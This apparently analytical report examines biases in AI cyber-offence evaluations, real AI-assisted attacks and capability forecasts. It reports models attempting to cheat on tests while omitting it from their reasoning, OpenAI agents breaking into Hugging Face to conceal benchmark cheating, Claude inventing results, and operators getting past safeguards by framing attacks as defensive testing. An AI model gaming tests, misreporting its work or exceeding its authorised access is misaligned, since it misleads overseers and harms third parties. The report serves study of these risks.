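*Capture the Flags* (2026) proposes altering public puzzles without changing how they work. If an agent solves the original but fails on a lightly disguised version, it probably relied on memory. But a heavier disguise can make the puzzle harder to analyse, so failing on that version doesn't always prove memorisation.

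An agent's familiarity with the flaws in a test seriously biases forecasts about zero-days, but matters much less for forecasts about attacks on neglected systems. If the victim hasn't fixed a flaw, a remembered exploit is as useful to a criminal as a new one.

### How often agents break the rules

An agent can also get a high score by finding the answer online or attacking the test's own software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined this in the institute's cyber tests. It counted any action that the rules forbade or that fell outside the scope of the task. An automated monitor read the full record of each run, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports what it found:

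| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

Subtracting these percentages from AISI's published scores would be wrong, because they count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI also says that its staff check the records by hand before publishing and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results includes a successful cheat. That check depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

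Other testers check less carefully. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed documents from the four developers in its study that evaluate cyber abilities, and found that none reported checking the results of those evaluations for cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues then measured how much cheating can raise scores. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from a public collection called Cybench, along with web access and no rule against looking up solutions. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating.

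The 15-point gap overstates how much cheating inflated the score, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Honest solutions rose to 36.0% under a mild rule against cheating and to 34.4% under a stricter one, so the original score was probably about six points too high. The difference is clearest for Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 puzzles without a rule, only 8 of them honestly, but solved 20 honestly under the milder rule. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so chance may explain some of the changes for individual models. Some of the honest solutions may also have come from memory.

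*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's study of CAISI's older test records, found much lower figures. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the runs on Cybench and 4.8% on a set of tasks that required agents to exploit known flaws. These are shares of all runs, including failures, and the tests used older models, so the figures don't conflict with those of Kouremetis and colleagues. The difference does show that an inflation rate from one test can't be used to correct the results of another.

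Cheating can make results on long tasks almost meaningless. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### When a shortcut still shows skill

A shortcut can invalidate an agent's test score and still reveal a dangerous ability. It helps threat forecasters to know whether the same shortcut would work for an attacker outside the test.

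CAISI found GPT-5 copying answers to Cybench puzzles from websites. Such successes are no evidence of hacking skill, and the shortcut would not work in a real attack, because nobody publishes the contents of a company's database for an intruder to copy. In other tests, models had to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw but overwhelmed it with data instead. This did not show whether they could exploit the flaw. It might still suit a criminal who wanted the server offline, but overloading a server is an old and simple attack, so it adds little to the threat.

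The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed much more skill. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to hide earlier cheating on ExploitGym. Their benchmark scores were worthless, but they had broken into a real company. Testers should report such cases separately, because counting them as ordinary successes or failures would lose this information.

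### Costs that tests leave out

Agents on The Last Ones face no penalty for setting off alerts. Results from tests with active defenders range from no clear effect to complete protection, so they don't provide a single figure for correcting success rates measured without that penalty. But even a small risk of being stopped at each step adds up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps carried a 2% chance that someone would notice and stop the attack, the agent would avoid this only 52% of the time, and a success rate of 80% would fall to about 42%. However, an alert stops an attack only if someone acts on it in time.

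The range also gives the agent access to the network from the start. A complete attack also requires a way in, so it will succeed less often unless the break-in always works. RangeBench tests a break-in, but its success rates are probably too high for a typical company because every entry host had a flaw that an agent had already exploited. Attackers don't always need such a flaw, though, since they can trick an employee into revealing a password or buy stolen access from another criminal. Zero Energy's router error gave its agents a similar head start.

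UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards disabled. The results therefore overstate what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, though the tests don't measure by how much. The safeguards may not protect against misuse for long, because similar abilities soon appear in models that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI estimated that this takes four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked none of its attempted attacks in the joint tests.

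Headlines often describe the best run, as they did for Zero Energy. An agent that succeeds once can also do much worse on average, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones.

Counting the best of several attempts can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the agent triggered 56% of the kernel flaws in its first run and 52% in its second. Together, the two runs covered 63%, compared with about 79% if they had been independent. More attempts raised the total only to 64%. The combined score is a fair measure for an attacker who can retry.

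### The direction of each bias

| Test feature | Effect on the estimate | Size, where there is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted path | Too high for a randomly chosen network | Unknown |
| Only ranges that an agent has solved | Too high | Probably 3 points or less on RangeBench |
| Familiar flaws or puzzles | Too high for new flaws, fairer for old ones | From no clear effect to about double |
| Cheating counted as success | Too high | About 6 points on Cybench |
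| Cheating counted as failure | Too low | About 8 to 10 points on Cybench |
| No penalty for alerts | Too high where someone responds | Unknown |
| Access given at the start | Too high for a complete attack | Unknown |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary accounts | Open models catch up in about 4 to 7 months |
| Best of several attempts | Too high for a single attempt | 64% instead of 56% in *Patch-to-PoC* |
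| Awkward tools | Too low | 3 instead of 37 of 40 networks in the Incalmo tests |
| Small token budget | Too low, especially on long tasks | About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens |

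## Do real networks and real incidents agree with the tests?

Most estimates of how far test results differ from an agent's real abilities come from other tests. Evidence from working networks and real attacks provides a separate check, and it broadly confirms that agents can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in real systems at low cost. It is much less useful for estimating how often agents succeed, because most failed attacks never become public.

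### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. All of them started with student-level access and reported any flaws they found. The researchers scored each flaw for seriousness and technical difficulty. They counted only what the agents found in their first ten hours, to match the time asked of the professionals.

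They also built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to helper agents and a separate module checks their findings. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mix of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers.

| Participant | Rank | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
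| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The study's summary cites the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but the $18 version came seventh, still ahead of half the professionals.

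False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. The two ARTEMIS versions made 22 reports, of which 15 were valid (68%), compared with 69 of the professionals' 71 (97%). In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

ARTEMIS also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same software and moved on. But working through text commands helped it with an older server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into that server, and none of the professionals did.

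Lin and colleagues then asked the GPT-5 version to look for four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, giving it different amounts of help. It succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and found each flaw at least once. The researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. RangeBench's results are consistent with this, since telling agents which services were vulnerable raised their success far more than shrinking the network did.

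ARTEMIS found flaws in a network of 8,000 hosts, but its task was different from those in the ranges. An agent on a range has to reach one particular goal, while ARTEMIS could report a flaw anywhere, and a larger network has more machines that someone may have neglected. The study therefore doesn't show that agents could carry an attack through a network of thousands of machines.

Some simpler tests reveal little about how scaffolds differ. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference of about one puzzle, but on the university network its score was nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS. Incalmo, which had done well on simulated networks, got stuck in the early scanning stage with GPT-5 and reported nothing. This supports the suspicion that much of Incalmo's success came from expertise its designers had fitted to their test networks. Each system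 was run only once, however, so the exact ranking could easily change.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Blocking them would have made the task harder for both the professionals and the agents. But the models all date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

### A flaw in AISI's own cloud platform

In July 2026, AISI tested newer models on a copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of attacks on the copy, which held no real data but had the same defences as the live version. The test helps fill a gap left by Zero Energy, which had no cloud services.

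The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. Using less than £150 of tokens, one model found a five-step route that let any user get into other users' work. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the route and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The £150 may not include failed attempts, but the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens across every model and method, so failures can't have added much. Staff time probably cost far more.

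AISI compared three ways of using the models:

- **Reading the source code.** This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to check them, so the method that was easiest to start took the most human time.
- **Running an agent on the live copy.** The agent could try out its ideas, and this method found the five-step route.
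- **Working with a security researcher.** The researcher approved each action and followed up the best leads. This also found the route.

AISI gives much less detail about how the models compared. Every model found something worth fixing, and the most capable ones combined several flaws. AISI also says their strengths differed, but it doesn't name the models or give their success rates, so nobody can use the case to rank them.

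The exercise also tested monitoring that the organisation relies on every day. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. Even a noisy agent may therefore go undetected, depending on which monitoring system the victim has installed.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack carried out without the owners' permission, unlike both of these exercises. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got the model to do this by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

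Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords and sorting data. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was about 10 to 17%. The true rate could be higher if Anthropic could not confirm some intrusions.

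The 80 to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how important that share was. People chose the targets and decided when to begin exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's part may have been a formality or essential to the attack.

This division of labour fits Irregular's finding, from about the same time, that models were poor at strategy. Because the operators supplied the strategy, an agent that would have failed alone on a long cyber range could still carry out most of a real attack.

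Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most ranges capture only part of this problem because they count a false claim as a failure, while in a real attack it can also lead people to pursue something that doesn't exist.

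### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence that current models can break into a defended company is an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models trying to find the answers to ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and found new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. They used at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, but only after the models had reached a production database.

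The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. It cited five sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber and AISI's ranges. Together, these had already shown models finding flaws in real software, writing exploits and taking over simulated company networks. The argument concerns only what the models could do, not whether they would attack another company to cheat on a test.

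A break-in of this kind was clearly possible, since Irregular had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had found zero-days in widely used software. The argument is weaker as evidence that the tests implied a break-in was likely, because Sol was then still failing most of FrontierCyber's challenges and most of its attempts on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI also made the argument after the event, and its author accepts that the details would have been hard to predict.

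Two later findings make the incident harder to compare with the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model was an internal research model, so Sol's published scores were only an indirect guide to that model's abilities. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days.

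Most published ranges test one agent at a time, but a large group can be almost certain to succeed even when a single agent scores low. For example, if each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.9%. These agents were not independent, and nobody knows their individual chances.

### How much AI was there in the attacks of late 2026?

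From October to early December 2026, governments and companies reported a wave of attacks, many of which officials or journalists linked to AI. The evidence for that link varies a lot.

The best evidence comes from investigators who recovered the attackers' tools. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server. It analyzed software patches to identify the flaws they fixed, then wrote exploits and ran them without human approval. The server also held victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

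Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published neither the number of successful break-ins nor a verified list of victims, so the success rate is unknown even though the automation is well documented. The Russian comments in the code also don't prove where the operator came from.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July left similar evidence. *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Israeli security company Dream found 1,395 of the attackers' files online. Over four days, up to eight agents at a time had mapped 21 government systems, broken into at least 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream couldn't tell which language model the agents ran on.

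Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attack was AI-assisted, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. One security executive quoted there called it "near-autonomous" rather than fully autonomous, because people had chosen the targets and assembled the system.

Anthropic, Dream and Google each described their case as a different kind of first. Anthropic called its case the first attack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. Dream described the first end-to-end autonomous attack seen against a government, and Google described the first case in which a system went from finding a flaw to exploiting it with no human involved.

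In other cases, officials confirmed the use of AI without publishing the evidence. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that a publicly available AI tool had been misused in an attack detected on 22 October. He didn't name the tool, but Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* says Politico identified it as ARTEX, the framework that Roh and colleagues tested against decoys.

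The US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader claim, that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar frameworks (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected. Its claim is credible because it can examine the victims' systems, but the claim doesn't establish how much of the work the AI did.

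In Canada, AI involvement is still only suspected. Officials "believe" that attackers with AI-enabled tools were behind activity in government networks, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). One related breach, of an export permit system, affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* calls the AI involvement "suspected" in its text but not in its headline.

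The official account of the breaches at American intelligence agencies changed within days. On 25 November, *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reported that officials saw no wider attack. By 4 December, US officials suspected that hackers tied to China had used ARTEX against several agencies, including the CIA and FBI, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Beijing denies such allegations.

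Part of the case for AI involvement seems to be that so many break-ins succeeded at once, which enikos.gr's *New York Times* presents as a sign that AI made access easier. This is weak evidence by itself, because a newly published flaw in common software or a large team of human hackers could have the same effect.

Some events have no established connection to AI. Greig's article lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice alongside CISA's warning, without saying that AI played a part in each. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of the recent outages in US computer systems. Incident response companies told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That suggests attacks have risen, but it doesn't show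 how much of the rise AI caused.

### Where the incidents match the tests

The incidents mostly involve familiar methods. CISA says that the frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the tactics. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* says that the frameworks can find "relatively simple" flaws. Canadian officials saw attackers go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. The real targets were probably easier, which supports the argument that many working networks are weaker than the networks in the hardest tests.

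Unreliable results appear outside the tests too. After developers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and were probably written by AI. It also found that the new attack tools leave obvious traces, which matches agents' poor test scores for avoiding detection.

But one espionage group used AI to avoid detection in a way that a test of a single intrusion would not measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group, which it links to Russia, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Low evasion scores may therefore understate what attackers can achieve when they use AI to prepare their tools before an intrusion.

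Evidence about zero-days is growing but harder to interpret. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers had allegedly used a framework called Cairn to discover one while breaching universities in Asia. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That count covers all attackers, so it doesn't measure how many of the flaws were found by AI.

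None of these incidents clearly matches what the best models did on Zero Energy, except perhaps the Hugging Face attack. This is not good evidence that Zero Energy overstated the models' abilities, because the attackers Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity in those cases on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

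### Why incident reports are a biased sample

Failed attacks rarely become public, which makes success look far more common than it is. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 50, or 5%. If investigators learn of half the successes but only 2% of the failures, they will know of 25 successes and 19 failures, an apparent success rate of 57%.

The successes that investigators see are not typical either. Google and Dream learned about their cases from files that the operators left exposed online, so careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for misuse related to cyberattacks includes only people who used Claude and got caught. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones.

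A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. France's cybersecurity agency wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no attacks using AI against French targets, according to Journal de l'économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*. Nine months later, Google published its evidence about French websites. Attackers may have started using AI in the meantime, or investigators may have become better at recognising it.

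It is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI because the victim usually sees only the commands that reach its systems. Very fast activity suggests automation, but ordinary scripts are fast too. An agent that works slowly through well-known tools can look like a person. Investigators often have to guess whether AI was involved unless they recover the attacker's files or the model's developer finds the account the attacker used.

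The organisations that publish these reports also have interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell AI, both used their reports to encourage defenders to adopt it, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. A government may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than an old flaw that nobody fixed. These interests don't make the reports false, and some of the most useful details are unflattering to the companies that published them, such as Claude's invented results and OpenAI's loss of control over its own test.

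Model developers could correct some of the bias, because their records include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Anthropic's figure of roughly 30 targets is valuable because it lets readers compare the handful of successes with the number of targets. But when attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer cannot see what they do with it.

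## How well have forecasts held up, and what can these limits tell a forecaster?

Reports of real attacks rarely show how often agents fail, so forecasters mostly extrapolate from test results. Since 2025, such forecasts have repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve. Forecasts of how attackers would use the models have been somewhat more accurate.

### How testers compute a time horizon

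The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. AISI got these times for its short cyber tasks by timing experts on over a third of them and using experts' estimates for the rest.

The testers then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A common choice is:

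chance of success at a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines as the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 16 minutes if *k* is 1 and 32 minutes if *k* is 2.

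AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This time horizon applies only to tasks like those in AISI's set, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI has too few cyber ranges to compute a horizon for attacks on whole networks.

Testers measure the pace of progress by plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months.

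### Estimates of the doubling time

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. The British government published that figure in December, in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for models since late 2024.

Over one year, a 16-minute horizon would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate, to about 45 minutes, and about 5.9 times at the second, to about 94 minutes. After two years, it would be about two hours at the first rate and nine hours at the second, so a forecaster who had used the older estimate would be badly wrong.

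Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. In mid-2025, Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. A 2026 study by the company Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, tested ten security professionals as well as models. The table compares these results with METR's for software tasks, as given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

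| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | About five years to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | – | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
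| METR | Software | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |

Both Lyptus Research and METR found faster growth when they looked only at recent years. Progress has therefore probably sped up, but the estimate also depends heavily on the period chosen. A change of period may explain some of the fall in AISI's figure from 8 months to 4.7.

Peters's estimate was closer to AISI's February figure than AISI's own November estimate was. This may be luck, because Peters's tests had weaknesses, including only one attempt per task, as Peters (2025) acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons*.

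The horizons themselves are even harder to compare across studies. Peters put the best 50% horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025. Lyptus Research put it at about three hours for two models, one of them Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If both figures were on the same scale, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks, much faster than either study found. The gap must come largely from differences in the studies' tasks, human timings and budgets. Forecasters should therefore take a horizon and its growth rate from the same study.

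### Why AISI's cyber horizon stopped working

Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon only if it fails some of the longer tasks. AISI's set has six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. When a model solves all the longest tasks, the results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200.

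AISI tests models with a token limit and a simple scaffold, both of which lower scores. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the published horizons for the best models partly depend on the limit.

Six tasks are also a very small sample. If they were chosen at random from possible long tasks, solving all six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A perfect score therefore can't confirm that a model is 80% reliable at this length, or rule out that it is almost perfectly reliable at much longer tasks.

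AISI also has only a few human timings for those six tasks. If its times for long tasks were double the true values, the horizons near that length would also be about double. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon would be wrong by 4.7 months.

The trend also depends on a small number of models. To check this, AISI left out one model at a time, and the estimated doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even that range means growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The check would not reveal a problem with the tasks, because every model attempted the same ones.

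A larger set of tasks still leaves the growth rate uncertain. METR uses 96 software tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to about 5- to 11-fold growth a year.

Anyone who planned with AISI's eight-month figure would have had less time than they expected. Still, calling it a failed forecast is a little unfair, because AISI described its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

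### Zero Energy and the official forecasts

Engadget reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, its hardened network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but progress still outpaced them.

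One reason may be that difficult tests take a long time to build. Zero Energy took five months, and if the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would more than double in that time. Newer models may be able to complete a range by the time it is ready, even if it was well beyond the models available when designers started work.

The router error leaves some doubt about how badly this forecast failed. AISI was presumably forecasting for the network it meant to build, where the models would have had to break in through the external hosts. If the models had needed several more months to manage this, the forecast might have been right for that network.

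The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 has a more mixed record. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means roughly 25 to 35% on the British government's probability scale. Google's exploit_agent and the accidental break-in at Hugging Face came close to such attacks, though the first seems to have used fairly simple flaws and no attacker planned the second. Even if one of them counts, it is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

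The NCSC's statement that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop" is harder to defend, because the NCSC gave no probability for it. In the same assessment, it also said that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. By late 2026, a general-purpose commercial model could take over a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, but only with the model's safeguards off.

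Other parts of the assessment have held up well. The NCSC expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks mainly by improving existing methods, and CISA later said the new attack frameworks were faster but used familiar tactics. The NCSC also expected attackers to exploit newly announced flaws even sooner. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw five hours after its fix appeared.

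Nearly all the forecasts that failed predicted slower progress than occurred. A forecaster could give wider ranges, but errors in the same direction are also a reason to expect faster progress. The estimates should not shift very far, however, because most of these errors came from one institute and concern the same few months of progress, and journalists are more likely to report a forecast that failed than one that came true.

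### From a test result to a threat estimate

Even a perfect forecast of what models can do would not be enough to predict harm, because attackers also need access to a capable model, enough skill to use it and a reason to try. The harm also depends on how often they attack, how well victims defend themselves, and what the attackers do once they get in.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. They then used incident data and expert interviews to find each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They argue that the main danger is a steep drop in the time, effort or skill these stages require.

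Suppose writing an exploit accounts for 70% of an attack's cost and scouting the target for 5%. If AI made exploit writing ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall by 63%. Making scouting ten times cheaper would reduce the total by only 4.5%. A high score on a scouting test would therefore be much less alarming than a high score on an exploit-writing test.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges. It solved 6 of the 10 easiest and 5 of the other 40. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. Their method of looking for bottlenecks has held up better than this conclusion, which was reasonable in March 2025. Within 18 months, GPT-6 Astra was finding zero-days in a modern phone.

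Murray and colleagues, whose model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts, success rate and damage, went on to estimate each factor for nine kinds of attack. They break down the chance of success into steps, all of which the attacker must complete:

chance of success = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2, given step 1) × … × *P*(last step, given the one before)

They then draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which produces a spread of possible yearly damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause.

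These estimates are very uncertain, and Murray and colleagues warn against treating them as a forecast. Human experts provided figures for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. Where they could compare the two, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. For the two kinds of attack where AI seemed to reduce the damage, part of the reduction arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data.

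### What happens when a bottleneck gives way

The simulated experts often described narrow bottlenecks and said attacks would become much more effective once AI overcame them. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack companies, and 10% of them can get a capable model and know how to use it. Each of those 100 attackers makes 20 attempts a year.

An attempt has a 30% chance of getting into the company's network. Once inside, the agent has only a 2% chance of reaching its goal, which makes this step the bottleneck. Defenders fail to stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. The expected number of successful attacks is:

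100 attackers × 20 attempts × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 6 a year

| Change from the starting point | Successful attacks a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $6 million |
| Chance of getting in doubles to 60% | 12 | $12 million |
| Chance of reaching the goal rises from 2% to 60% | 180 | $180 million |
| The same, and half of the 1,000 people can use a capable model | 900 | $900 million |
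| Chance of reaching the goal rises to 60%, but defenders stop 95% of attacks | 18 | $18 million |

While the bottleneck lasts, large improvements elsewhere make little absolute difference to the damage. Once it is overcome, the damage rises thirtyfold even if nothing else changes. This can happen quickly: if reaching the goal took 32 equally difficult steps, each step's success rate would only have to rise from about 88% to 98%.

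After the change, even a perfect agent inside the network would raise the number of successful attacks only from 180 to 300. Wider access could still multiply that number by ten, and better defence could reduce it to almost nothing. Tests of a stage of an attack are therefore most useful to a forecaster before models have mostly mastered it. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy suggest that tests of break-ins and of defended networks would now be more informative than tests on another range without defenders.

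The example assumes that the factors are independent, but a company that leaves a way in probably also monitors its network badly. Suppose that half of companies have a 50% chance of letting an attacker in and a 90% chance of failing to stop the attack, while both chances are 10% at the other half. The averages are still 30% and 50%, but about 23% of attacks get past both obstacles instead of 15%. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one.

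Attackers and defenders also respond to change. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that companies have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, which limited how many targets anyone could attack. If agents make attacks more successful, more people may attempt them.

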